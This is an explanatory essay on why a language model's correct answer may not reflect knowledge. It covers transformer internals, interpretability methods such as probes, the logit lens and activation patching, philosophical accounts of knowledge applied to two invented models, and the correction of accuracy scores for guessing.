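# Knowing the answer and giving the correct answer in language models

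## How a model turns a question into an answer

A large language model is a program that continues text. Given a question, it computes a probability for every possible next fragment of text, outputs one fragment, and repeats this until the answer is complete. Training on a large amount of text stores many facts in the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour, so people say the model "knows" things. They usually check what it knows by asking it questions and marking the answers. But knowing an answer and giving the correct one can each occur without the other, in models as in people.

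| | The answer is right | The answer is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Knows | A resident of Canberra names Australia's capital | A father calls one of his children by the other's name |
| Does not know | A pupil who skipped the chapter ticks a box at random and hits the right one | The same pupil ticks another box and misses |

An accuracy score, the share of answers that are right, separates the columns of this table but not the rows, so it doesn't show whether the answer was known. Suppose one pupil knows 60 answers in a four-choice exam of 100 questions and guesses the other 40. On average, ten guesses are right, and the pupil scores 70. A second pupil knows 80 answers but gets 15 of those wrong by mistake, then guesses five of the other 20 correctly and also scores 70.

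Telling the rows apart requires evidence about how the answer was produced, which is hard to get from a pupil. If a language model's parameters are public, researchers can record every number it computes between the question and the answer, and look for the places where a correct answer is lost.

### From the question to the printed word

The question "What is the capital of Australia?" is easy for current models, but a model could plausibly get it wrong because Sydney is bigger and more famous than Canberra.

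Software first splits the question into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, and the version that nostalgebraist examined in *interpreting GPT* (2020) turns each token into a vector of 1,600 numbers. Words are not always split where a reader would expect, and the splits differ between models. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, for example, needs four tokens for "Colosseum" (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, *PatchLens*, 2026). At this stage each vector encodes little more than which token it came from, and none contains anything about Canberra yet.

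From here on each position in the text has its own running vector, which researchers call the residual stream. A transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, is a stack of layers, and each layer changes the stream only by adding to it:

hₗ = hₗ₋₁ + aₗ + mₗ

Here hₗ is the vector after layer l, aₗ is what the layer's attention part adds, and mₗ is what its multi-layer perceptron, or MLP, adds. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) sets out this view of transformers. The stream is only the sum of the starting vector and everything the layers have added so far, so whatever one layer adds stays there unless a later layer cancels it.

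Attention moves information between positions. An attention layer consists of several heads that run in parallel. For each position, a head computes a set of weights over only that position and the earlier ones, and adds a weighted mixture of information from them to the stream. The MLP works on one position at a time. It expands the vector into a much wider one, applies a simple non-linear function to each entry, and shrinks the result to the original size. MLPs often retrieve facts, according to the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026). In the simplest picture, MLPs at the position of "Australia" add facts about the country to the stream, and attention carries the relevant one to the last position, where the answer has to appear. *MicroLens* (2026), which presents a viewer for the residual stream, calls this transfer by attention a "handoff".

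Several things can go wrong before the last layer. The fact may be *missing*, either because the model didn't store it in its parameters during training or because the wording of the question doesn't bring it out. A fact is encoded if some suitable context brings it out, and recalled if an ordinary question does. The fact may also be present but *unused*, for instance if an MLP adds "Canberra" to the residual stream at "Australia" but no attention head carries it to the final position. Or it may be *lost*, if a later layer cancels what an earlier one added or adds a larger contribution towards "Sydney".

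After the last layer, a normalisation step rescales the vector at the final position to a standard size. A fixed matrix W, the output projection (also called the unembedding), then turns the vector into one score for each token in the vocabulary:

z = W · norm(h)

These scores are the logits. Since the stream is a sum, each logit is a sum too. *Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions* (2023) expresses each logit as one term for the starting vector plus one for every attention and MLP layer. Normalisation complicates this only a little, because for any one input it acts roughly like multiplication by a constant.

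This makes it possible to track how each layer changes the margin, which is the difference between the logits of two competing answers. Suppose "Canberra" leads "Sydney" by 2 points before the last layer. If the last layer contributes −1 to the margin, Canberra still leads by 1. If it contributes −3, Sydney leads by 1. This replacement of a correct intermediate answer in the last layer is called a late override. The model can also fail at this stage because the output projection weights some directions of the vector heavily and others hardly at all, so information in the last hidden state can have little effect on any logit.

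A function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities that add up to one. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) gives it in its usual form, with a temperature T that the user can set:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

The sum in the denominator runs over the whole vocabulary. With just three candidate tokens and invented logits, the numbers come out like this:

| Token | Logit | T = 0.5 | T = 1 | T = 2 |
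|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canberra | 5 | 87.9% | 70.5% | 54.7% |
| Sydney | 4 | 11.9% | 25.9% | 33.1% |
| Melbourne | 2 | 0.2% | 3.5% | 12.2% |

Temperature (T) changes how far apart the candidates are but not their order. The odds between any two candidates depend only on their margin and T.

A decoding rule then picks one token from these probabilities. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) compares sampling to throwing a dart at a stick divided into pieces, where each piece is a token and its length is that token's probability. Greedy decoding always takes the longest piece. Top-k sampling keeps only the k longest pieces before the throw. Top-p sampling keeps the smallest set of pieces whose combined length reaches a threshold such as 0.9, so the number of candidates changes with the shape of the distribution. *Beyond Tokens* (2026), a survey of decoding methods,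 notes that a fixed k can let gibberish through when the distribution is sharply peaked.

In the example, greedy decoding always prints "Canberra". Plain sampling at T = 1 prints "Sydney" about one time in four, and top-p sampling at 0.9 still allows this because it removes only "Melbourne". When "Sydney" is printed, the right answer had the highest probability but the random draw selected another. A random draw can also select a right answer that had only the second or third highest probability, which is one way to get a lucky guess.

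Each pass through the network yields one token. The program appends it to the text and runs the network again, and the new run uses only the parameters and the text so far. If the reply opens with "The capital of Australia is", the model names the city on about the sixth pass. If it wrongly writes "Sydney", every later pass has "Sydney" in its input, and the next sentence may describe the harbour. Models that write out their reasoning first repeat this process hundreds or thousands of times before they answer, and each token can supply a missing step or introduce a mistake.

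### Instruments for looking behind the answer

The simplest test is to ask a model the same question many times, with sampling switched on, and count how often it gives each answer. This requires no access to the model's internals. If a model asked for the capital of Australia replies "Canberra" 20 times out of 20, it gives that answer reliably, but the test doesn't show why. A model with a firmly stored error would reply "Sydney" just as consistently. Repeated sampling can also miss rare answers. If "Canberra" has a 1% probability on each try, it has only an 18% chance of appearing at least once in 20 tries and a 63% chance in 100.

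When a model's output probabilities are available, researchers can score an answer without sampling it. They feed in the question followed by "Canberra", take the probability of each answer token given the tokens before it, and multiply these probabilities together. The result measures how likely the model is to produce that exact string. It doesn't measure how likely the model is to express that meaning in any wording, because "Canberra", "It's Canberra" and "Canberra, of course" are different strings that divide the probability among them, and because each additional token makes the product smaller.

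A probe is a small classifier applied to a model's hidden state, often no more than a weighted sum of the numbers in it. To build one for correctness, researchers run the model on a few thousand questions with proposed answers, save the hidden state at a chosen layer and position, and label each answer right or wrong. They fit the weights on most of these examples and test them on the rest. If the probe succeeds, information about correctness can be read from the hidden state. As Barez and colleagues stress, the model's later layers may still not use that information. A flexible enough probe may also be computing correctness itself, in which case its success may not be evidence of what the model knows.

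The logit lens, which nostalgebraist introduced in *interpreting GPT*, needs no training. It applies the output projection to the stream at an intermediate layer, as though the network stopped there. On the Australia question, it might give nonsense in the early layers, "Sydney" around the middle and "Canberra" near the end. This shows which tokens score highest at each depth, but not whether the later layers rely on them. A layer that gives nonsense may also hold the answer in a form that the output projection can't decode.

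Two later versions try to correct for the format. The tuned lens learns an adjustment for each layer, but it is trained to match the model's final output, so it can hide the intermediate steps that a researcher wants to find. The Jacobian lens, from Anthropic's *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), replaces the remaining layers with their average linear effect on present and future outputs, estimated over a thousand prompts.

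Probes and lenses only read a model's internal state. To test whether the answer depends on something inside the model, researchers have to change that thing and run the model again, which is called a causal intervention. The crude form is ablation, in which they set a component's output to zero or to its average over many inputs, or skip a whole layer. *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (Csordás, Manning and Potts, 2025) skips layers by passing the residual stream on unchanged. If the answer changes from "Canberra" to "Sydney", it depended on the missing part. Ablation cannot show what that part contributed, because removing a layer that detects only that the text is an English question might disrupt the answer just as much.

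Activation patching is more selective, because it swaps in a value from another run. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) describes the procedure, which can be applied to questions about capitals. A researcher runs the model on "The capital of Canada is" and saves its activations, then runs it on "The capital of Australia is" while overwriting the activation at one layer and one position with the saved one. If the output shifts from "Canberra" towards "Ottawa", that activation carries information that distinguishes the two countries. The comparison excludes everything the prompts share, including the language, the sentence form and the request for a capital. Pairing the Australian prompt with "The largest city of Australia is" instead lets the researcher trace how the model selects the attribute.

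The effect is usually a matter of degree. Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026), in *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, express it as a fraction:

restored = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted)

Each term is the correct token's margin over competing tokens. "Clean" refers to the original prompt, "corrupted" to an altered prompt that calls for a different answer, and "patched" to the altered prompt with one activation replaced by its value from the original run. If the three margins are 2, −3 and 1, the patch reverses four fifths of the drop in margin. A negative fraction means the component works against the correct answer.

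The direction of the patch also matters. Putting a clean activation into a corrupted run tests whether that activation is sufficient to restore the answer, while putting a corrupted activation into a clean run tests whether the clean one was necessary. The two tests can give different results. Suppose two attention heads each carry "Canberra" to the last position. Either is sufficient on its own, so disabling one changes nothing, and a researcher who tried only that would wrongly conclude that the head plays no part. Some models also contain backup heads that become active only when others fail. In either direction, a patching result is established only for the kinds of prompt tested.

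Many of these methods give each answer a score, such as a probability, a probe's output, or the share of samples that agree. Researchers measure how well such a score separates right answers from wrong ones with the AUC (area under the curve). This is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen incorrect one, with ties counting half. For example, if three correct answers score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4 and two incorrect ones score 0.6 and 0.2, there are six pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer. The correct answer scores higher in all of them except 0.4 against 0.6, so the AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83. A score that does no better than chance has an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect score has an AUC of 1.

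AUC depends only on the order of the scores. Halving all five scores leaves it unchanged, so it doesn't measure whether a score of 0.9 goes with a 90% chance of being right. What AUC measures also depends on which answers are compared. Ranking "Canberra" above "Sydney" for a single question is a different test from ranking answers across a thousand questions, where a score can do well just by separating easy questions from hard ones.

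## What knowing requires beyond being right

Probes and patching experiments can show that a model's hidden state contains "Canberra". Whether the model *knows* that Canberra is the capital of Australia depends on what knowledge is, which philosophers have argued about since Plato. Almost all hold that knowledge requires truth, so nobody can know that Sydney is the capital, however sure they feel. They disagree about what else knowledge requires.

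Two invented models illustrate the disagreement. The training text of the first, the *lucky model*, mentioned Australia's capital only once, in a comic novel whose author had picked a city by sticking a pin in a map and happened to hit Canberra. The model gives "Canberra" a probability of 95% when asked for the capital in any ordinary wording.

The *blocked model* was trained on hundreds of atlases and encyclopedias that name Canberra as Australia's capital. It answers "Canberra" when asked "Which city did Australia build to be its capital?" But it answers "Sydney" when asked "What is the capital of Australia?", because a late layer adds a large contribution towards the more famous city. The model encodes the fact, but the plain question doesn't elicit it.

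### Belief, and reasons for belief

The simplest account holds that knowing requires only belief in addition to being right. Crispin Sartwell defended it in papers from 1991 and 1992, starting from the idea that knowledge is the goal of inquiry. If people want justification only because it leads them to true beliefs, then it is a means to that goal and not part of it. If they want it for its own sake, then inquiry has two separate goals, and "knowledge" no longer names a single one. *‘Knowledge is true belief’ rebutted* replies that a defender of justification can accept one side of this dilemma without difficulty.

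*Defining Knowledge* (Fierro, Dhar and colleagues, 2024) reports Sartwell's reply to the objection that lucky guesses would count as knowledge. Sartwell argues that a guess isn't a belief, because a belief belongs to a system of related beliefs. This rules out a model that gives three cities equal probability and prints "Canberra" on a random draw. But the lucky model still knows on Sartwell's account, since it strongly favours one answer and may well go on to place Australia's ministries and embassies in Canberra too.

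Alvin Goldman rejected true belief as a full account of knowledge, but he allowed a weak sense of "know" in which true belief is enough. For instance, a teacher credits a pupil with knowing a date because the pupil gets it right, without asking for reasons. *Goldman on Knowledge as True Belief* objects that the teacher probably assumes the pupil has reasons. People who read an accuracy score as a measure of knowledge may likewise be assuming that the model has reasons for its answers.

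The traditional account makes that assumption explicit. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Analysis of Knowledge* gives it three conditions, and finds the need for something like the third already in Plato's *Theaetetus*:

1. the statement p is true;
2. the person, S, believes it;
3. S has a good enough justification for this belief.

Gettier (1963), in *Is Justified True Belief Knowledge?*, showed that a person can have a justified true belief and still not have knowledge. He assumed that people can have good reasons for believing something false, and that good reasons for a belief also support whatever a person correctly deduces from it.

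In Gettier's first case, Smith and Jones have applied for the same job. The president of the company has assured Smith that Jones will get it, and ten minutes ago Smith counted ten coins in Jones's pocket. Smith deduces that the man who will get the job has ten coins in his pocket. Smith himself will get the job, and he happens to have ten coins in his pocket, but he knows neither fact. His conclusion is true, he believes it, and he has good reasons for it, but it is true because of the coins in his own pocket, not those in Jones's.

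A model can end up in Smith's position. Suppose it treats Sydney as Australia's capital, and someone asks for the local time in the capital. It works out the time in Sydney and gets the right answer, because Canberra, the actual capital, is in the same time zone. A reader may catch the false step if the model writes out its reasoning, but can't detect it from the time alone.

It is less clear what would count as justification for a model. The comic novel justifies the lucky model's answer if any sentence in the training text will do, but probably not if the model has to tell novels from atlases. Kim, Kim and Thorne (2025), in *From Evidence to Belief*, gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o questions together with explanations that reached the right answer by guesswork or vague memory. On a set of science questions, GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 73% without any evidence to 88% with these explanations, not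 far below the 91.5% it reached with proper evidence. Its stated confidence fell slightly, from 92.5% to 90.2%, whereas proper evidence raised it to 98.6%. But confidence measured by token probabilities or repeated sampling rose a little with the lucky explanations. So the models adopted answers that their sources had reached by luck, and only their stated confidence fell. Both models date from 2024, and GPT-4o answered just 200 questions from each dataset.

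### Reliable processes, sensitivity and safety

In "What Is Justified Belief?" (1979), Goldman proposed that a belief is justified if the process that produced it tends to produce true beliefs. Seeing and remembering qualify, while guesswork and wishful thinking don't. The believer doesn't need to be able to give reasons, which makes the account easier to apply to a machine.

The difficulty is saying which process produced a given belief, since every belief results from many processes at once, some broad and some narrow. Philosophers call this the generality problem. The lucky model got its answer by learning from comic novels, which is unreliable, and also by learning from printed text, which is fairly reliable. The blocked model stored "Canberra" through a good process, but the process it uses to answer plain questions about capitals may be reliable for France and Japan, where the capital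 is also the most famous city, and unreliable for Australia and Turkey.

Robert Nozick took a different approach in *Philosophical Explanations* (1981). He dropped justification and asked what the person would believe if things were different. Besides true belief, his account has two conditions:

- *Sensitivity*: if p were false, S would not believe that p.
- *Adherence*: if p were true in slightly different circumstances, S would still believe that p.

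Nozick asked whether a person would still believe something if it were false, holding fixed the method they used to form the belief. He imagined a grandmother who sees that her grandson is well. Had he been ill, the family would have told her he was fine to spare her the worry, and she would have believed them. But she knows he is well by looking at him, and had he been ill, looking would not have led her to believe he was well.

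The lucky model fails the sensitivity test. If Australia's parliament had moved back to Melbourne in 1950, the novelist's pin would still have hit Canberra, and the model would still reply "Canberra". The blocked model's stored answer does better on this test, since the atlases would have listed Melbourne. The blocked model fails the adherence test if its method is answering the plain question, because it replies "Sydney" even though Canberra is the capital, but it passes if its method is answering the other question.

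Ernest Sosa argued in 1999 that sensitivity is too strong a requirement for knowledge. Someone who drops a rubbish bag down the chute of an apartment block knows that it will soon be in the basement. The person would still believe this if the bag had snagged on the way, so the belief isn't sensitive. Sosa replaced sensitivity with *safety*, which requires that S would not believe that p unless p were true. Despite the similar wording, the two conditions concern different possibilities. Sensitivity depends on what the person would believe in the nearest possibility where the bag isn't in the basement, even if that possibility is far-fetched. Safety depends only on possibilities close to the actual one, so the belief is safe if chutes hardly ever snag.

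Duncan Pritchard connected safety to an account of luck in *Epistemic Luck* (2005). On this account, an event is lucky, roughly, if it matters to someone and happens in the actual world but not in most of the nearby possible worlds where the relevant starting conditions are the same. A nearby world can still be improbable. A lottery ticket is very unlikely to win, but only a few balls would have to fall differently for it to win.

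Pritchard also distinguished harmful luck from harmless luck. A person who comes across evidence by luck, such as by overhearing a conversation, can still gain knowledge from it. But a person does not have knowledge if, given their evidence, their belief is true by luck. Models learn some facts through the harmless kind of luck. If only one careful atlas in the training text mentioned an obscure town, the model was lucky that the text included the fact, but it did not get the fact right by luck.

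### Which possibilities are close to a language model

Philosophers usually rely on intuition to judge which possibilities are close for a person. For example, a driver could easily have looked away for a second, but could not easily have grown up speaking Finnish. A language model can be varied in several different ways, and the two invented models get different results for each.

| What varies | Lucky model | Blocked model |
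|---|---|---|
| The random draw | Replies "Canberra" 95% of the time | Usually replies "Sydney" |
| The wording of the question | Replies "Canberra" | Replies "Canberra" to some wordings and "Sydney" to others |
| The novelist's pin, before training | Replies with whatever city the pin hits | No change |
| The capital itself, before training | Still replies "Canberra" | Stores the new capital |
| The capital itself, after training | Still replies "Canberra" | Still has "Canberra" stored |

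If a researcher varies only the random sampling and the wording of the question, the lucky model's answer will look very safe. The luck shows up only when the training text changes, which is hard to test because it requires retraining the model. Consistency across samples and paraphrases is therefore good evidence that a model has firmly stored an answer, but weak evidence that it could not easily have been wrong.

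Plain sampling gives every token in the vocabulary some probability, and on Pritchard's view a different draw is a close possibility even if it is improbable. A strict safety requirement would then rule out knowledge for any sampled answer but allow it under greedy decoding. It seems odd for knowledge to depend on a setting that doesn't change the model's parameters. Pritchard's own condition is looser, since it tolerates error in a few nearby cases unless they are among the very closest. One could also apply safety to what the model has stored and treat the draw as part of how the model produces the answer.

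Testing for knowledge of arithmetic requires another kind of variation, because 7 × 8 is 56 in every possible world. The belief that it is 56 couldn't have been false, even if it came from a coin toss. Pritchard therefore looks at the other beliefs that the same method could easily have produced. For a model, that means asking similar questions, such as 7 × 9 and 8 × 8.

The last row of the table shows that, once training is over, changes in the world can no longer alter either model's parameters. Reynolds (2026) builds an account of truth-tracking for language models around this limit in *Grounding Without Corrective Control*. He uses "truth-tracking" in a more modest sense than Nozick, to mean the support that makes it reasonable to expect a system to keep getting things right in neighbouring cases. A model trained on text that people checked and corrected inherits some of that support.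 A model connected to a database, a sensor or a program that runs its code also has live support, because new discrepancies can affect its output.

Reynolds gives the example of a citation that a model produces only because it fits the genre. The citation may be correct, but the way the model produced it gives little reason to expect that. The sentence "The sample contains 3.2 mg of lead" is equally true whether it comes from a calibrated instrument or from a model that has seen many such numbers, but if the instrument were miscalibrated, later checks would reveal it. Reynolds predicts that different kinds of support should help with different problems. Retrieving documents should help when a model lacks a record, and comparing several of its own answers should help when it lacks coherence. He offers these predictions as tests for others to run and concedes that a simpler theory, based only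 on what information is available to the system, could make the same ones.

### Success through competence

A belief is safe if it could not easily be false, but it can be safe for the wrong reason. In Pritchard's example, Temp reads the temperature of a room off a thermometer. The thermometer is broken and fluctuates at random, but a hidden helper adjusts the heating so that the room always matches it. Temp's beliefs are safe, yet he doesn't know the temperature, because the room is following the thermometer. A test for a language model would have the same fault if somebody had compiled the answer key from that model's own answers. Temp's case led Pritchard to require that, to count as knowledge, a true belief also be due to the believer's ability.

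Sosa had already built an account around that idea, which he explained with an archer in *A Virtue Epistemology* (2007). A skilful shot can hit the target without hitting it *because* of the archer's skill, as when one gust of wind blows the arrow off course and a second blows it back. For Sosa, knowledge is a belief that is true because of the believer's competence. Suppose the blocked model happens to print "Canberra" on a random draw, despite its late layer. Good training had made the model favour the right answer, the late layer shifted it towards a wrong one, and the draw happened to produce the right one anyway. The printed answer is right, but not because of the competence the model gained in training.

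Linda Zagzebski's version adds motive, requiring an act of intellectual virtue to aim at the truth and reach it because of that virtue. Fierro and colleagues retell her case of a conscientious judge who follows an impeccable procedure but convicts the wrong man, whom someone then secretly swaps for the real killer. The right man goes to prison, but not because of the judge's virtue. The lucky model fails on both Sosa's and Zagzebski's accounts, since nothing it does well explains why "Canberra" is correct. It is harder to tell whether any model could pass Zagzebski's test, because the model would need motives, while Sosa's account requires only a disposition to get things right.

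Timothy Williamson thought the search for extra conditions was a mistake. In *Knowledge and Its Limits* (2000), he argued that knowing is a mental state in its own right, and that it is better to explain belief and justification through knowledge than the other way round. He still held that knowledge requires truth and belief, but claimed that adding further conditions to these never gives something equivalent to knowledge.

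Williamson supported the claim by arguing that knowledge helps explain behaviour. A burglar ransacks a house all night because he knows there is a diamond in it. Another burglar believes this only because someone told him, wrongly, that the diamond was under the bed. His belief that it is in the house is also true, but he would look under the bed, find nothing and probably leave. The example suggests a kind of evidence to look for in a model, though it doesn't give a definition to check the model against. If a user challenges its answer, the lucky model has only a single sentence from a novel to fall back on, while the blocked model has many connected facts, even though its first reply is wrong.

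### The examinee who is sure he is guessing

All of these accounts require belief, and the blocked model makes that requirement harder to defend, since it replies "Sydney". Colin Radford argued in 1966 that knowledge doesn't require belief, using an example that Moon describes in *Knowledge and Belief*. Tom quizzes Jean, who went to a French-Canadian school and sincerely says he knows no English history. Jean answers reluctantly and is surprised to get a good number right, including 1603 for the death of Elizabeth I. Later he vaguely, and correctly, recalls learning some English history at school.

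Radford reasoned that so many correct answers can't be a fluke. They show that Jean once learned these dates and hasn't forgotten them. So he remembers them, and a person knows what he remembers. But Jean doesn't believe that Elizabeth died in 1603, because he thinks he is making it up. Radford concluded that Jean knows she died in 1603 without believing it.

Some philosophers denied that Jean knows. Keith Lehrer allowed that Jean "knows the correct answer", but argued that he doesn't know *that* Elizabeth died in 1603, since he doesn't know that his answer is correct. Radford would reject that last step, because he argues that people can know something without knowing that they know it. David Armstrong thought the case too unclear to test a theory with. In 1988, Radford answered that philosophers had learned their definition from a narrow range of examples.

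In *Knowing That P Without Believing That P*, Myers-Schulz and Schwitzgebel (2011) asked non-philosophers about Kate, an examinee who has memorised the date, panics in the last minute of an exam, feels that she has to guess, and writes "1603". Of 30 respondents, 87% said Kate knew the date, while 37% of another 30 said she believed it. That supports Radford, but when the question used "think" instead of "believe", 77% said yes. Myers-Schulz and Schwitzgebel suggest that some people may have taken "think" to mean something like "suspect".

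One explanation of the gap uses Gilbert Ryle's idea that "know" is a word for a capacity and "believe" is a word for a tendency. A juggler who can keep six balls in the air but drops them on most attempts has the capacity without the tendency. This description fits the blocked model well, since it has the capacity to produce "Canberra" but tends to produce "Sydney" when asked the plain question.

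Rose and Schaffer (2012), in *Knowledge Entails Dispositional Belief*, agree that Kate knows and argue that she believes as well. On their view, the relevant kind of belief is information available to the mind, whether or not the person is consciously endorsing it. People still believe that 7 + 5 = 12 when they are asleep, for example. Their first survey confirmed the earlier result, with 18 of 35 people saying that Kate knew but didn't believe. They then added a question about Dave, who had studied the same history and was asleep. As Moon reports, 83% said that Dave believed the date, and of those who said that Kate knew, 72% now said that she believed too, up from 36%. The extra question may have led people to read "believe" in a new way as much as it revealed what they already thought. Either way, their answers depend heavily on which sense of the word they have in mind.

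Moon also describes a survey by Murray, Sytsma and Livengood (2013), which found that people who said a cash register knows a customer's total were less likely to say that it believes the total. Critics later argued that people credit Kate-like characters with belief when asked only whether the characters think so "on some level". These critics left the cash register out of their follow-up because it raised deeper questions about what has a mind.

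Radford's argument doesn't transfer directly to the blocked model, because the evidence that Jean remembers is his correct answers, and the blocked model's answer is wrong. Evidence that the model has the fact must come from other questions or from an intervention on its internals. Jean is also unsure, whereas the model may give "Sydney" a high probability. Armstrong suggested that an examinee like Jean might hold two conflicting beliefs at once, and that may be the better description of a model that names different capitals in answer to different questions.

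### Competence, performance and masked abilities

In *Aspects of the Theory of Syntax* (1965), the linguist Noam Chomsky distinguished a speaker's knowledge of a language, which he called *competence*, from the actual use of it, which he called *performance*. Tiredness, distraction and limited memory all affect performance, so a speaker who loses track of a long sentence and gets the verb wrong still knows the grammar. Chomsky later insisted that this knowledge isn't an ability, because someone who loses the power of speech after an injury and regains it without new learning must have had the knowledge throughout.

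Rose and Schaffer describe Kate's panic in similar terms, borrowing an example from Mark Johnston. A carefully packaged glass doesn't break when someone strikes it, but it is still fragile, and the packaging only *masks* its fragility. In the same way, Kate has the date stored in memory, but panic keeps it from reaching consciousness. Sosa allows for something similar in skills. A good driver keeps the core of her competence while asleep, even though she can't drive then.

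The late layer in the blocked model could be a mask of this kind. But any wrong answer could be excused this way, so we need independent evidence that the ability is there. With the glass, we get that evidence by removing the packaging. The equivalent test for the model is to remove the late layer's contribution and see whether it answers "Canberra". Copying in an activation from a run where the model had just read "Canberra" would prove much less, since the activation could supply the answer instead of uncovering it. Hints have the same weakness, because a model that agrees when someone asks "Isn't it Canberra?" may agree just as readily about Perth. Further training on the correct answer may also give the model an ability it didn't have before.

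### Five definitions turned into tests

Fierro and colleagues tried to make the philosophical definitions precise enough to test on models. They counted a model as believing a statement if it gives the statement high confidence relative to the alternatives, and they wrote a condition for each of five definitions. They also asked survey respondents to rate a one-sentence version of each definition from 1 to 5. The last two columns show the shares who agreed (4 or 5) and disagreed (1 or 2).

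| Definition | Condition for a model | Philosophers | Computer scientists |
|---|---|---|---|
| True belief | It believes p and everything that follows from p, and believes nothing that contradicts p | 49% disagreed | 52% agreed |
| Justified true belief | It believes p, and there is a rationale or source for p | 47% agreed, 34% disagreed | 57% agreed |
| Knowledge as basic | Its "knowledge bank" includes p | 84% disagreed | 57% disagreed |
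| Virtue | It believes p, and only truthfulness motivates the belief | 62% agreed | 57% agreed |
| Useful prediction | It probably believes p and the relevant truths that follow from p | 60% disagreed | 31% agreed, 36% disagreed |

Llama-3-8B-Instruct's answers about platypuses show how the tests differ. The model said that platypuses are mammals, that they have fur and lay eggs, and that mammals don't lay eggs. The last two answers imply that platypuses aren't mammals, so the model failed the test for true belief. It passed the test for useful prediction because mammals hardly ever lay eggs. It also passed the test for justified belief because its step-by-step explanation correctly described platypuses as egg-laying mammals.

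The failure may be due more to the test than to the model. "Mammals don't lay eggs" is an ordinary generalisation, like "birds fly", and a zoologist might say it too. Requiring a knower to believe everything that follows from p is also extreme, since anyone who accepts the axioms of arithmetic would have to believe every theorem. Most work on models sets too low a standard instead. As Fierro and colleagues point out, researchers often credit a model with knowing a fact if it completes one sentence correctly, such as "The capital of Germany is", even though it might name Hamburg in a different sentence.

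Fierro and colleagues' conditions for knowledge don't always match the views of the philosophers they cite. They attribute justified true belief to Nozick, whose account is based on sensitivity. Their "knowledge bank" could contain falsehoods, which Williamson's account rules out, so the strong rejection of that definition is weak evidence about his view. Their test for justification is also easy to satisfy by luck, because a source in the training text that plainly states p would be enough, and the lucky model has one. They suggest a stricter test for virtue, which is to check, for example with a probe, whether the model distinguishes reliable from unreliable training text.

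The survey also asked about language models directly. Among philosophers, 54% said models don't have knowledge and 11% said they do. Computer scientists split almost evenly, with 31% against and 34% in favour. More people in both groups, 24% of philosophers and 55% of computer scientists, accepted that models could have knowledge in principle. The survey had 105 respondents, about 53 of them philosophers and 38 computer scientists, who volunteered through mailing lists and personal contacts. Differences of a few points therefore mean little, but the gap between the two professions is large.

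Of the two invented models, the lucky one counts as knowing the answer on some accounts but not others, mainly because the accounts differ on whether a belief's origin matters. Whether the blocked one counts as knowing it depends mostly on the separate question of whether information that comes out only under some wordings is a belief.

| Account | Lucky model (right by accident) | Blocked model (fact stored, reply wrong) |
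|---|---|---|
| True belief (Sartwell) | Knows | Knows, if the stored fact is a belief |
| Justified true belief | Knows, if a line in a novel is a good enough reason | Knows, if the stored fact is a belief |
| Reliable process (Goldman) | Depends on whether the process is learning from novels or learning from text | Knows, if the stored fact is a belief and the process is the one that stored it |
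| Sensitivity and adherence (Nozick) | Doesn't know | Knows by the method of answering one question, but not by the other |
| Safety (Sosa, Pritchard) | Doesn't know, if other training texts count as nearby | Knows, if the stored fact is a belief |
| Competence (Sosa) | Doesn't know | The stored belief can qualify, but the printed answer can't |
| Virtue (Zagzebski) | Doesn't know | Knows only if a model can aim at the truth |
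| Knowledge as basic (Williamson) | Doesn't know | No general test; the model's use of related facts is evidence |
| Memory without belief (Radford) | Knows, if picking up a line from a novel counts as learning | Knows, even if it doesn't believe |
| Capacity (Ryle, Myers-Schulz and Schwitzgebel) | Has the capacity, but on poor grounds | Knows, and may not believe |

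## Correct answers without knowledge

The lucky model is right about Canberra because of where a novelist stuck a pin. There are also more ordinary ways for a model to get an answer right without knowing it, and some require more knowledge than others.

| How the model gets it right | Example | What the model does know |
|---|---|---|
| Blind chance | It gives four options equal probability and the draw lands on the right one | Nothing that helps with the question |
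| Skewed prior | It answers "2" to a maths problem it can't solve, because 2 is a common answer | Which answers are common |
| Shallow cue | It says Kye Ji-Su is a South Korean citizen because the name sounds Korean | What is usually true of people with such names |
| Elimination | It rules out two of four options and picks one of the others at random | That two options are wrong |
| Faulty reasoning | It makes two mistakes that cancel out | Perhaps part of the method |

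A correct answer is pure luck only when the model guesses blindly. A model that eliminates two options has partial knowledge, though it still needs luck to choose among the rest. The Korean name is a harder case. If nine in ten people with such names are South Korean citizens, relying on the name gives the right answer nine times in ten, far more often than blind guessing. But the model would give the same answer if Kye Ji-Su were Canadian, so it is using knowledge about names without knowing anything about this person. Asking about people who are exceptions to the pattern can reveal this, because a model that relies on the name will get them wrong, while a model that recalls the facts will get them right.

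### Correcting a score for guessing

Blind chance is the easiest of these to correct for. Suppose each question has m options, and a model knows the answers to a share k of the questions and picks at random on the rest. Its accuracy a is then

a = k + (1 − k)/m

and solving for k gives

k = (a − 1/m) / (1 − 1/m)

A model with 62.5% accuracy on four-option questions has k = (0.625 − 0.25)/0.75 = 50%. It guesses on the other half of the test and gets a quarter of that half right, which is 12.5% of all questions. One in five of its correct answers is therefore a guess, though the formula can't identify which ones. On yes-or-no questions, the same accuracy would mean the model knows only 25% of the answers and three in five of its correct answers are guesses.

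In *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026) use the general form of this correction, (score − chance)/(1 − chance), to compare tests with different numbers of options. A result of 0 means chance level, 1 means a perfect score, and a negative result means worse than chance.

The formula assumes that a model without the answer is equally likely to pick any option. It overestimates k when the model can rule options out. If the model in the example could always eliminate two wrong options on the half of the questions it doesn't know, it would get half of those right. Its accuracy would be 75%, and the formula would put k at 67% instead of 50%. The formula underestimates k when a wrong option is tempting. If the model always picks options like "Sydney" when it lacks the answer, it gets none of those questions right, so its accuracy is 50% and the formula puts k at 33%.

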